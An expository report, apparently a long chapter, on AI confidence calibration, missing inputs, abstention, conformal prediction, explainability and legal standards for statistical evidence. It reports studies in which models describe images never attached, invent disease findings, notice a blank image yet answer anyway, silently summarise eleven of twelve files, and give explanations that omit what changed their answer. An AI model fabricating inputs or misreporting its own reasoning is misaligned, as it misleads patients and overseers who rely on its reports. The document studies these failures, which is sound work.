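The tests of SuffiCE used three Qwen models and Kimi K2.6, with three datasets: emergency admissions with one of four abdominal diseases, cases based on the US medical licensing exam, and questions that take three facts to answer. Compared with the same score before training, SuffiCE lowered the Brier score by 20% to 60% and raised AUROC by up to 0.16. AUROC measures how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones.

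Some questions require linking facts from several paragraphs. For example, the first paragraph names a religion, the second names its first convert, and the third names the person whom that convert appointed as arbitrator. Given only the first two paragraphs, the untrained model answered just 6% of such questions correctly, but its confidence averaged 0.71. Its confidence rose with each paragraph, whether or not that paragraph made the question answerable. After training, its average confidence with the same two paragraphs was 0.16.

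In a medical example, a two-day-old boy is vomiting bile and has a swollen abdomen. The correct diagnosis is Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells, and only a biopsy confirms it.

| Evidence shown | Right answers out of 10 | Confidence before training | Confidence after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| History and X-ray | 4 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 10 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

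The trained model is still too confident on the history alone. But its score now jumps when the biopsy arrives, so a doctor could tell that something important had been missing.

SuffiCE's better Brier score on the emergency admissions seems to come from training on incomplete evidence. Li and colleagues trained another model for the same number of steps but only on complete cases, and it scored 0.130, against 0.098 for SuffiCE.

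The calibration doesn't carry over well to new data. A model trained on the exam cases ranked the emergency admissions better than an untrained one, but its Brier score was worse, at 0.167 against 0.124. The exam cases were harder, so its confidence scores were too low on the easier admissions. The test sets were also small, with 60 admissions, 63 exam cases and 80 questions, and the researchers chose what to withhold. A hospital could reasonably use the training method, but it would have to redo the calibration on its own patients.

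### Medical questions without the right answer

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The models were GPT-5, two older OpenAI models and two small open models, all well behind today's best.

One experiment added warnings to the questions, such as a note that some clinical details might be incomplete. Even with the strongest warning, no model's average confidence fell by more than about four points. The researchers count this as a failure to register uncertainty, but that seems unfair. They had not removed any details, and accuracy stayed about the same, so there was little reason for confidence to fall.

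In their other experiment, they replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and treated that as the right choice.

| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Confidence with the right answer present | Confidence with it removed | Wrong with confidence of 0.8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 0.91 | 0.86 | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36.8% | 0.90 | 0.87 | 42.4% |
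| Mistral-7B | 23.8% | 0.99 | 1.00 | 76.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 0.81 | 0.69 | 18.6% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 15.6% | 0.91 | 0.97 | 82.8% |

GPT-5 abstained less than most of the others, yet it made by far the fewest confident mistakes because its confidence dropped by 12 points. A buyer who looked only at abstention would have ranked it second from last. The drop was still much too small, since its accuracy went from 83% to 19%. LLaMA-3's confidence actually went up. (Its published figures don't quite add up: the paper gives it more confident errors than errors.)

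The design probably makes the models look worse at abstaining than they are. The questions contained all the clinical facts, so a model that could work out the missing answer had to choose between a wrong option and a false statement that the information was insufficient. A "none of the above" option would have been fairer. The design doesn't excuse the confidence scores, though, because nothing in the test pushed a model to state 0.97 for a wrong option.

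### Images and files that never arrived

A missing image should be easy to detect. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, questions about images in 20 categories without attaching any images. On average, the models described details of the non-existent image more than 60% of the time, without any sign of doubt. Adding instructions of the kind that evaluators often put in their prompts raised the rate to 90–100% for most models.

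When an upload fails, someone who believes they have sent a photograph of a mole may still get back a diagnosis of melanoma. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro about five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each, and the findings it invented tended to indicate disease, including heart attacks and skin cancer.

A vendor's high score on an image test doesn't show that the system uses the images. On six well-known image benchmarks, four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy when they got no images. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on a set of chest X-ray questions. It beat the leading models, and radiologists by more than 10% on average, without ever receiving an X-ray. The buyer can run the test again without the images, and if the score hardly changes, the original score is weak evidence of how the system uses images.

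Models differ widely in how they respond to missing images. In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) tested nine open models with blanked-out images. The Qwen3-VL models refused to answer in 93% to 98% of cases, while Pixtral-12B answered in 72%. Across all nine models, 28.1% of cases showed signs that the model had detected the blank image but made up an answer anyway. In 80% of those answers, nothing in the text indicated that the image was blank.

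A good result on one kind of damage may not hold for another. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) gave five models an explicit "unknown" option. With no image, none chose it. Under heavy visual noise, Gemma-12B chose it 78% of the time and the largest Qwen3 model 81%, but with black instead of noise, the figures were 9% and 5%. How a model is allowed to decline probably matters too, because the Qwen3 models that refused reliably in Hong and Quan's test could do so in their own words.

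AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, can finish a task without mentioning that an input was missing. For example, someone who asks for a summary of twelve files might get a polished summary of only eleven.

A fairly simple way to test whether an agent reports a missing file is to delete one and read the agent's output. It would be safer still if the software that opens the files logged every failure and printed the log beside the output, so that readers don't have to rely on the agent to mention them.

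### When the inputs change after testing

Testers can only remove or damage inputs in ways they have thought of. Distribution shift is any difference between the data that developers built or tested a system on and the data it receives in use. For example, a hospital might buy a new scanner, or a benefits office might redesign its claim form. The old test results may then no longer apply, even though every input is complete and undamaged.

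In *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift*, Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues tested software for search-and-rescue robots on computer-generated images of a disaster training arena and on photographs of the real arena. A terrain classifier was poorly calibrated on both. Its accuracy fell only from 60.4% on the generated images to 58.1% on the photographs. Its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.385 to 0.403, a change that could be due to chance with so few images.

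Another program, which marks out regions of an image, labelled only 6.0% of the pixels in the simulated scenes and 1.0% in the real ones. Its accuracy rose from 54.0% to 98.5% and its ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.035, but these figures cover only the pixels it labelled. Anyone who had only the accuracy and the ECE could easily miss that the program left nearly all the pixels unlabelled.

Recalibration can fail in the same way. The researchers fitted temperature scaling on simulated images, then applied it to the photographs. The terrain program's ECE fell from 0.403 to 0.067, but the other program's rose from 0.035 to 0.642 because the correction lowered confidence that was too high on the simulated images but not on the photographs. Testing on a few dozen labelled photographs from the real arena would have shown this before anyone relied on the correction.

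### Checking inputs before the model runs

An input-quality gate is a rule that stops weak inputs from reaching the model. It might block a score if the blood results are missing or more than six hours old, if a photograph is all one colour, or if the name on a scan doesn't match the request. In the example of 1,000 outputs, a gate that sent the 100 incomplete cases to a person would raise the system's accuracy to 92% on the remaining 900. Staff would handle 100 more cases, including 72 that the system would have got right.

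The tests on single inputs show where a gate is worth its drawbacks. In the invented hospital results, blocking cases without blood results makes sense, but blocking those without a heart rate would waste time. In *Repair What Matters*, Hägele and Traub (2026) apply similar reasoning to repairs. Their method estimates how much each missing value adds to a prediction's uncertainty, so staff can fill in the most important values first. In experiments on data from several fields, this improved the models' performance significantly more than existing practices did.

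A gate catches only the defects that somebody wrote a rule for, so a stale record can pass because every field is filled in. A detector for unfamiliar inputs is more general: it measures how much a new input differs from the training data and flags it if the difference is too large.

But a system can still be right about an unfamiliar input. Argüello Ron and colleagues found that a simple program could distinguish their simulated images from their photographs almost perfectly, using only the average and spread of the colours. If that program had been used to detect unfamiliar inputs, it would have flagged nearly every photograph, even though the terrain program was only slightly less accurate on them. Trusting an input because it looks familiar is more dangerous. A chest X-ray from the wrong patient can look completely familiar, but it provides no evidence about the patient in question.

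Software can also check whether an image fits the question. Ahmed and colleagues tested this check as a gate on one model, using SigLIP, a program that scores how well an image matches a text. The model still gave unsupported answers to 6.0% of the blank or wrong images, and the gate and model together failed to answer 25.8% of the questions that came with the right image.

### Training a model to abstain on weak inputs

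The simplest form of abstention is a cut-off on the confidence score, but it only helps if the score varies with the evidence. All 1,000 outputs in the opening example have a score of 0.90, so any cut-off either keeps the 100 incomplete cases or rejects everything. Abstention worked better with Li and colleagues' trained scores, which do vary with the evidence. When the model answered only the half of the exam cases it was most confident about, it got 74.0% right, compared with 65.4% using the untrained score.

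Ahmed and colleagues trained models to decline instead. They showed each training question four times: with the right image, a blank one, a wrong image of the same kind and an unrelated image. The model had to answer only the first time. (An earlier stage of the training taught it to match questions with images.) Across ten models and 15 training runs, the share of blank or wrong images that got an unsupported answer fell from between 45.0% and 88.2% to between 2.9% and 18.1%. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four runs, the results were:

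| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported answer, blank image | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Unsupported answer, unrelated image | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Unsupported answer, wrong image of the same kind | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Refusal, right image | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The improvement was smallest when the image was wrong but of the same kind, as when a hospital mixes up two patients' scans. An AI judge graded the answers, and a comparison with human graders suggests that it marked too many as unsupported, so the true rates are probably lower.

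Training a model on one kind of bad input helped with some other kinds but not all. After training on valid images and wrong ones of the same kind, the model gave unsupported answers to only 5.0% of unrelated images, down from 24.6%, but still to 62.4% of blank ones. After training on only valid and blank images, it stopped answering about blank images but still answered about 91.6% of the wrong ones. Training it to refuse unanswerable questions about a valid image helped little, and the overall rate of unsupported answers stayed at 77.3%. Because it is hard to predict which kinds of bad input a given type of training will help with, a developer should build training examples for each kind. The list from the single-input tests is a good place to start.

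Models that refuse bad inputs also refuse some good ones, and how many is hard to predict. The four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B differed only in their random starting point, but they refused between 3.5% and 25.0% of valid images. One run of a different model refused 44.3%. Adjusting a model's tendency to refuse once training is finished can lower this rate, but the model then gives more unsupported answers.

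### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction takes another approach to uncertainty. The system gives a set of possible answers, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. For a guarantee of 90%, a common version works like this:

1. Collect cases with known answers that the model didn't train on, say 99 of them.
2. Give each case a score for how badly the model did, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the right answer.
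3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th as the threshold.
4. For a new case, include every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.85, any answer with a probability of at least 0.15 goes into the set. For a patient to whom the model assigns probabilities of 0.55 for sepsis, 0.30 for pneumonia, 0.10 for heart failure and 0.05 for a drug reaction, the doctor gets "sepsis or pneumonia".

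The guarantee requires the old cases and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. It doesn't require the model to be accurate or its probabilities to be calibrated. If the cases are exchangeable, the new case's score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100 among the combined scores. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the right answer.

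This argument fails under distribution shift. If the 99 old cases had complete inputs and the new one doesn't, the new case's score is more likely to be near the top, and the system leaves out the right answer more than 10% of the time. The output doesn't show this, because the threshold and the advertised 90% stay the same.

Even without any shift, the guarantee is an average over all cases. If each of the 1,000 outputs at the start of this section were a set with one answer, the sets would satisfy the guarantee because 90% contain the right answer, but only 72% of those based on incomplete inputs do. An organisation can set a separate threshold for incomplete cases if it has enough of them with known answers. A 99% guarantee requires at least 99 such cases, because with fewer, only a set containing every possible answer is sure to meet the guarantee.

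A set that contains every possible label is always right but gives the user no information. When Argüello Ron and colleagues applied the standard method to their terrain program, it returned all five labels for every image, whether they asked for 95%, 90% or 80% coverage. The program put almost all of its probability on one label even when it was wrong, so most of the scores were practically identical and the threshold landed on the highest possible value. A version meant to correct for shift by giving more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones also returned all five labels.

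Adaptive conformal inference did better. It makes its sets larger after one misses the right answer and slightly smaller after one contains it. On the photographs it achieved 95.7%, 90.7% and 80.6% coverage, very close to the targets. The researchers call these sets informative, but at the highest coverage level they contained 4.2 of the five labels on average, which rules out little. At 80% coverage they contained about 2.5, which might help a robot choose a path.

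The method keeps coverage close to the target over a long run of cases but does not guarantee it for any particular case. It also needs the right answer soon after each prediction. A robot may detect within seconds that the ground is gravel, but a benefits office that waits a year for the result of an appeal would be adjusting its prediction sets to last year's claims.

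## Deciding when a good track record is enough

Suppose a hospital has thoroughly tested a scoring system and found that its scores match outcomes, drop when blood results are missing, and stay accurate for every group of patients. The system gives a new patient a score of 0.90, and nobody can find out why. Some doctors and philosophers think the system's record is reason enough to act, while others want evidence about this patient first. The argument for relying on the record is strongest in medicine and weakest when a system's output accuses somebody.

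### The case for trusting the record

Doctors often use treatments that nobody can explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. They had good reason to use both drugs because patients got better.

Plausible explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations, reasoning that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many expected to protect them. The researchers stopped the trial early because these people were getting lung cancer and dying at higher rates than the comparison group.

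A hospital that insists on explanations may end up with a worse tool. Suppose an opaque system finds 92 of every 100 tumours and a readable one finds 88. If the hospital chooses the readable one, it misses four more tumours in every 100, and being able to explain its other results doesn't help those four patients.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend computational reliabilism, the theory that people are justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that is right most of the time, even if nobody can follow the process. Their example is a system that calculates chemotherapy doses. They list four kinds of evidence that such a system is reliable: tests against known solutions and experimental data, checks that a result isn't a quirk of the model, a history of successes and failures, and the judgement of experts. They doubt that a second program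 can justify trust in the first by explaining it, because users would then need a reason to trust the second, which may be just as opaque.

Programs of that kind produce post-hoc explanations. A common type is the heat map, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced the result. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) report Ghassemi and colleagues' argument that such methods are useful for studying a system in general but not for judging a single output. If a heat map highlights a kidney, the radiologist can't tell whether the system recognised the kidney or reacted to something else in the same place.

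Explanations of a system's results can give entirely false reassurance. Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, describe one study in which explanation programs produced reassuring explanations for untrained models. In another, people reported about as much trust when the explanations had no real content as when they were genuine. But Hatherley and colleagues think critics of such explanations go too far. They cite an experiment in which radiologists identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when the system showed heat maps. The radiologists were also more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. This is good evidence that heat maps can help, but a hospital would have to repeat the experiment with its own system to find out whether its heat maps do.

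### What the record leaves out

Cinà and colleagues see no need to choose between testing a system and understanding it. They point out that trials often enrol patients unlike those in ordinary practice, and that the results go out of date. They also reject the comparison with drugs. An AI tool seems more like an X-ray machine, which only specialists may operate because its users need to know how it can fail. Unlike aspirin, a model might also become more or less accurate when a hospital replaces its scanner. Durán and Jongsma themselves note that Watson for Oncology, a system that recommends cancer treatments, was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen.

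A record can also be accurate and still mislead. Rich Caruana and colleagues reported that a neural network for predicting deaths from pneumonia ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. In the past cases they were, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept them alive. A hospital that used the score to decide who could go home would have sent home some of the people who most needed treatment. Testing the score against more past cases from the same hospitals would have confirmed the ranking without revealing this danger.

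Defenders of the track record can fairly reply that the network predicted deaths under the usual care, so the hospital should first test the score on the different decision it wants to use it for. But somebody has to notice that the decisions differ, which is much easier when anyone can see that the model treats asthma as lowering the risk.

Even a reliable score on the right question doesn't settle what to do. Durán and Jongsma describe a system that predicts whether a premature baby will develop a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups are trying to keep the baby safe, and both can believe the prediction. Durán and Jongsma conclude that reliability can justify believing a result without justifying any particular action.

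### Models that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that developers should build inherently interpretable models, which people can read directly, instead of adding explanations to opaque ones. She says a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful, because if it matched the original model in every case, it could replace the model. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong about one case in ten, and the user doesn't know which. An explanation may also contain too little information. In one of her examples, the heat maps showing why a photograph might contain a husky and why it might contain a flute look almost the same.

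Rudin denies that readable models are necessarily less accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Interpreting the results helped much more, because it let the team find and correct mistakes in the data.

Her best-known comparison involves COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It has more than 130 inputs and a secret formula. A model with only three rules had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for:

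- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences
- anyone with more than three previous offences.

It predicts no arrest for everyone else. A defendant can check these facts in a minute. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%, chance of containing at least one mistake. COMPAS also ignores how serious the current charge is. A judge could see this immediately in a readable model, but Rudin suspects many judges who use COMPAS don't know it.

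Rudin proposes banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable one exists. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. This seems easy to justify, since it would replace a general argument about accuracy with a measurement for each case. Rudin accepts that interpretability is harder to achieve for images, and a model with three rules can't write an intelligence report, so the comparison wouldn't always favour the readable model.

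A readable model does not necessarily provide grounds, either. A 19-year-old man can see that the three rules predict his arrest because he is 19 and male, but they predict the same for every other 19-year-old man in the county, including those the police will never arrest.

### Why a high probability may not be enough

Philosophers of law have argued for decades about evidence of this kind. In an example that goes back to L. Jonathan Cohen, 1,000 people watch an event, and 501 of them got in without paying. There are no ticket stubs or witnesses. The organiser picks one spectator, John, and sues him for the price of a ticket. In a civil case, the organiser has to show that the claim is more probable than not, and the probability that John didn't pay is 0.501.

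If this evidence is enough against John, the organiser could sue all 1,000 spectators and win every case, including 499 against people who had paid. Most people feel that John should not lose on this evidence, and a higher probability doesn't remove the problem. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) describes a version in which only ten of the 1,000 spectators bought tickets. The probability that John sneaked in is then 0.99, but convicting him still seems wrong. Convicting him on a video of him sneaking in would seem fine, even if such videos are misleading just as often.

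Courts often refuse to admit statistical evidence even when it makes a claim just as probable as other evidence would, as Enoch and Fisher point out in *Sense and "Sensitivity"*. But courts are not entirely consistent. In 1980, a Michigan appeals court held Hertz liable for damage by a yellow truck with a Hertz logo because Hertz owned 90% of such trucks.

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, suggests that John's case lacks evidence causally connected to what he did. In her main example, a taxi causes an accident at night, and six of every ten taxis in town belong to Red Cab. That figure has no causal connection to this accident. But if a witness says that the taxi looked red, its being red would explain why it looked that way. A drunken party for Red Cab's drivers that evening would also count, because it could explain why one of them caused an accident. Even statistics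 can count. If a firm's workforce has a very different racial mix from the local population, an intention to discriminate could explain both that difference and the firm's refusal to hire a particular applicant.

For Thomson, the causal connection adds something like a guarantee that the conclusion, if true, isn't true just by luck. Thomson doesn't claim that such evidence is more reliable, and an eyewitness can easily be wrong more often than a good statistic. How sure a person must be of having that guarantee depends on what someone else could lose by relying on their word. Someone who put cold chicken in the fridge this morning can tell a hungry friend that it's there, but they should check first if the friend would suffer something terrible if it were gone.

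Enoch and colleagues propose a different test, which they call sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. Suppose someone concludes from the one-in-a-million odds of winning that their lottery ticket lost. They would believe this even if the ticket had won, so the belief isn't sensitive. If they instead read the winning numbers in a newspaper, the belief is sensitive, even if the chance of error is also one in a million, because the newspaper would probably have printed their numbers if they had won. John's conviction fails the test because the attendance figures would be practically the same if he had paid.

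They then raise a serious objection to their own test. If you were choosing a legal system for your children, it would be perverse to choose one that convicts only on sensitive evidence over one that convicts fewer innocent people, so sensitivity can't matter to the law for its own sake. They think it matters because of incentives. If 98% of spectators sneak in and courts convict on that figure, John will be convicted whether or not he buys a ticket, so the law gives him no reason to buy one. It gives him a reason only if the evidence depends on what he does.

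The legal scholar Michael Pardo disputes this account, arguing that a different property, called safety, is what matters in law. Enoch and Spectre (2019) reply to him in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*. Enoch and colleagues' argument rests on incentives, so they see no practical reason to give statistics less weight where incentives are absent or other practical considerations outweigh them. A tumour doesn't respond to incentives, which may be why relying on a track record seems reasonable in a clinic but disturbing in a courtroom.

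### Is a calibrated score a bare statistic?

A system that gave every spectator at Cohen's event a score of 0.501 would be perfectly calibrated but would have no discrimination. Most real scores discriminate better because they depend on data about the individual, but a score can vary from person to person and still treat everyone in a group alike.

Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 claims, and its system scores them for fraud only by the claimant's occupation. Market traders file 100 of the claims, 90 of them fraudulent. Other people file the remaining 900, nine of them fraudulent. The system gives every trader's claim a score of 0.90 and every other claim 0.01.

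| Claimants | Score | Fraudulent | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market traders | 0.90 | 90 | 10 |
| Everyone else | 0.01 | 9 | 891 |

The score is perfectly calibrated and discriminates well, with an AUROC of about 0.95. Only ten of the 901 honest claimants get a high score, but those ten are the only honest traders in the group, and nothing they could have put on the form would have lowered their scores. The score is therefore no better for judging a trader than the attendance figures were for judging John.

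Suppose another system also gives a trader 0.90, but does so because she declared less income than her tax records show. If she had declared it correctly, the figures would have matched and her score would have been low. The score is sensitive, and it also passes Thomson's test, because a false declaration would explain the mismatch. It can still be wrong if the tax records belong to someone else with the same name, because she would then have got 0.90 even if she had declared her income honestly.

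The two tests sometimes give different results. Heavy debts might drive someone to fraud, so Thomson could count them as causal evidence, like the drivers' party. But the person would have the debts even if the claim were honest, so a score based on them isn't sensitive. Enoch and colleagues admit that their argument from incentives also seems to apply to evidence of motive, which people don't usually object to. An office would be wise to treat debts as a reason to examine a claim, and to look for more evidence before accusing anyone.

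It isn't always obvious which kind of score a system produces, even for a score from a chest X-ray, which looks like the best sort of individual evidence because disease changes the image. Rudin describes a neural network that had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on some X-rays and referred to the equipment. To the extent that its score depended on that word, it reflected which patients get a portable X-ray and provided no evidence from the patient's lungs.

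Testers can often reveal this with a variant of the tests on single inputs. They change only the part of the input that would differ if the conclusion were false, and see whether the score falls. For the trader, they would correct the declared income. They can also count how many people known to be honest in her occupation get a high score.

### A rule for choosing

These arguments suggest a rule for anyone who has a score but no grounds:

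1. If the output accuses someone, or would deny them something they have applied for or already receive, get grounds before deciding. Use the score only to choose which cases to examine.
2. Otherwise, if a mistake is cheap and easy to reverse, act on the score.
3. If a mistake is hard to reverse, check that the record still applies. People must be learning how cases turn out, including those where nobody acted, and the inputs must still resemble the ones in the tests. If either condition fails, treat the score only as a reason to investigate.
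4. If the record applies and there is time to check the grounds, check them before taking any step that can't be undone.
5. If there is no time, or nothing more to find out, act on the score provided that its record is better than that of the best alternative. Choose the most reversible action that will do the job.

The first step is the most open to objection, because it can increase the total number of mistakes. Suppose 100 claims have a score of 0.90 and 90 are fraudulent. If the office accuses everyone, it falsely accuses ten people. If it investigates first, it might find proof against 80 of the fraudsters and misread the file of one honest claimant. It then makes 11 mistakes instead of ten, but only one is a false accusation, and the other ten are failures to catch fraudsters. A parent choosing between these systems for their children would probably prefer the one that investigates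 first. The office also keeps most of the benefit of the score, since it still uses it to decide which files to open.

The rule gives different answers for a film recommendation, a tumour screen and a fraud accusation:

| | Film recommendation | Tumour screen | Fraud accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is someone accused or denied something? | No | No | Yes |
| Can a mistake be reversed? | Yes | A recall can, surgery can't | Only partly |
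| Do outcomes become known? | The same evening | After a biopsy, or years later | Often only after an appeal |
| Do inputs stay like those tested? | No, new films keep arriving | Until the scanner changes | Until the form or the rules change |
| Is there time to check? | It isn't worth it | Usually | Usually |
| What the score justifies | Showing the film | Calling the patient back | Opening the file |

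The film recommendation doesn't even need a good track record. New films often differ from the old ones, but the worst likely result is a dull evening, and the viewer can turn the film off.

In the tumour screen, a high score is enough to call a patient back, because another scan does little harm compared with a missed cancer. It is not enough for surgery, which is justified by a biopsy that a pathologist can examine without knowing anything about the model, so the shortage of explanations in this field matters less than it might seem. Only 18.8% of the studies in *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* used any explanation method, and most of those relied on heat maps.

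A low score is harder to check, because doctors don't biopsy patients who seem healthy. If the system misses a tumour, the patient may not find out until it is too late to treat. The hospital therefore has to track cancers that appear after an all-clear, and compare the system's misses with those of radiologists reading the same scans. If the system misses fewer and the scanner hasn't changed, the hospital can reasonably rely on the score, and insisting on a readable model could lead to avoidable deaths.

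For the fraud accusation, a score of 0.90 justifies only opening the claimant's file. Repaying the money later doesn't undo an eviction, and if the claimant never appeals, which may happen, the office will count a wrong accusation as a success. An investigator can compare the declared income with the tax records and check that the records belong to the right person. If the office has staff to examine only 50 of the 100 flagged files, it can accuse at most 50 people.

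## Asking for grounds and checking them

An investigator who opens the file on a flagged claim may find a tax record, a screenshot, a list of the databases the system searched, or the system's written explanation of its output. An outsider can check some of these far more easily than others, though a vendor may call them all "evidence". Even a successful check can prove less than it seems to.

### What a check can establish

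This table ranks the main kinds of grounds by how well an outsider can check them, with the easiest at the top.

| Grounds | What a successful check establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | The formal statement follows from its assumptions | Whether the statement matches the real question |
| Raw recording or image | What was in front of the camera or microphone | When and where, and what was out of shot |
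| Quoted source passage | Somebody wrote these words | Whether they were right, and still are |
| Independent corroboration | Two observers reached the same conclusion separately | Whether they share a source that nobody has found |
| Log of inputs and steps | What the system received and did | Whether its conclusion is true |
| The system's own account | What the system wrote about its reasons | Whether those were its reasons, and whether they are true |

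A machine-checked proof is an argument written in a formal language, such as Lean, so that a program can confirm that every step follows from the ones before. Nobody has to trust the proof's author, which is why this kind of ground comes first. But the program checks only the statement that somebody formalised. Suppose a benefits office gets a proof that its software never refuses a claimant with an income under £12,000. If the formal statement refers to the income in the database, the software can still refuse someone whose income a clerk mistyped. If the statement covers only claimants whose income is both under £12,000 and over £15,000, the proof succeeds but applies to nobody. Somebody who knows the office's rules therefore has to read the statement and its assumptions, though not the proof itself. A proof also can't establish physical facts, such as whether a ship has a centrifuge on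 board.

The main difficulty with a recording is usually establishing its provenance. A camera can calculate a hash, a short code that depends on every part of the file, at the moment of recording. Changing even one pixel almost certainly changes the hash, so anyone can later confirm that the file is unaltered, provided the original hash was stored where a forger couldn't reach it. The hash can't be used to detect a wrong camera clock or a staged scene.

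A quoted passage takes longer to check because the checker has to find it and read the surrounding text. A program can confirm that the words appear in the source, but deciding whether they support the claim often takes judgement. If a system writes that a vessel is carrying centrifuge components and cites a manifest that lists "machine parts", the citation is real but doesn't support the claim.

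Citation support can be measured as the share of citations that support their sentences, or as the share of factual sentences that have a supporting citation. Suppose a summary has ten factual sentences, eight of which have one citation each, and six of those citations support their sentences. The first figure is 75% and the second is 60%. A vendor who advertises only the first leaves out the two sentences with no citation. A system could reach 100% on that figure by citing a source for one obvious sentence and nothing else, so a buyer should ask for both.

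A second source adds less evidence the more it depends on the first. Suppose each of two informants would wrongly report nuclear parts on one harmless ship in ten. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about one harmless ship in 100, but if one informant is just repeating the other, both will be wrong about one in ten. The reports may look the same in either case, so the checker has to find out where each informant got the information.

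Investigators can use a log to answer questions they can't answer any other way, though it can't show that a conclusion is true. In February 2024, the US struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, asked about one of the people who died. A military spokesperson replied that they could not tell whether specific strikes had relied on machine learning. With a record of which programs contributed to each target, they could have. Logs rank low because the organisation that runs the system usually keeps the log too, and an outsider may be unable to confirm that it is complete.

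The system's own account of its reasons comes last, although it is often the easiest to read. It is useful mainly as a list of claims to verify. If a chatbot writes that the manifest names a controlled part, an officer can check the manifest.

### Evidence for a conclusion and explanations of a model

Explaining why a model produced an output doesn't show that the output is true. A feature attribution, for example, shows how much each input raised or lowered the score. Heat maps do the same for images. For a market trader with a fraud score of 0.90, an attribution might start from an average score of 0.10, add 0.60 because her declared income doesn't match her tax record, and add 0.20 because she recently changed her bank account.

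If the tax record belongs to another woman with the same name, the accusation is false, even though the attribution numbers stay the same and may describe the model perfectly. The investigator needs the tax record, and the attribution helps only by showing which record to open.

A bad explanation can also accompany a good conclusion. A system might report pneumonia and point to a shadow in the left lung when its score came from the word "portable" on the X-ray, as in Rudin's example. The explanation is unfaithful because the stated reason did not produce the output. If a radiologist finds the shadow anyway, the doctor still has grounds for treating this patient. But the hospital now has a false idea of when the system works, and the next patient's X-ray may have the word but no shadow. Faithfulness therefore matters most to people who test, buy or repair a system. Someone deciding a single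 case can often manage without it if they have evidence they can check.

A tester can measure the faithfulness of an explanation by changing whatever the system claims to have relied on. If a lending system cites low income for a refusal, the tester raises the income and runs the application again. A second refusal is evidence against the explanation, but it isn't conclusive, because the applicant's debts alone might have been enough for a refusal.

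Another way to check a model's explanations is to plant a hint, such as a note in an exam question that a professor favours answer B. The tester finds the cases where the hint changed the answer, then counts how many of the explanations mention it. If the hint changed 200 answers and only 50 explanations mention it, the other 75% left out something that changed the answer.

The experiments on missing images by Asadi and colleagues are also evidence about faithfulness. The models described images that nobody had attached, so the descriptions can't have been faithful accounts of what the models relied on.

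Readers can't count on noticing when grounds are missing, either. *LLM Forensic Evaluation*, presented by Nias, Aryal and colleagues at a 2026 symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), reports ratings of 240 language-model answers to questions like whether an approaching object is a ship, or whether to engage an enemy vessel or retreat. Raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how plausible it was, how well it helped the reader understand and how easily someone could act on it. The researchers averaged these three scores to measure surface quality. Raters also scored each answer's "grounding transparency", meaning how clearly it indicated its sources, assumptions or other basis.

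Grounding averaged about 2.4, well below the three surface qualities. None of the 240 answers averaged 5 for grounding, while 27 did for helping the reader understand. Thirty-five answers (14.6%) fell into the group with high surface quality and low grounding.

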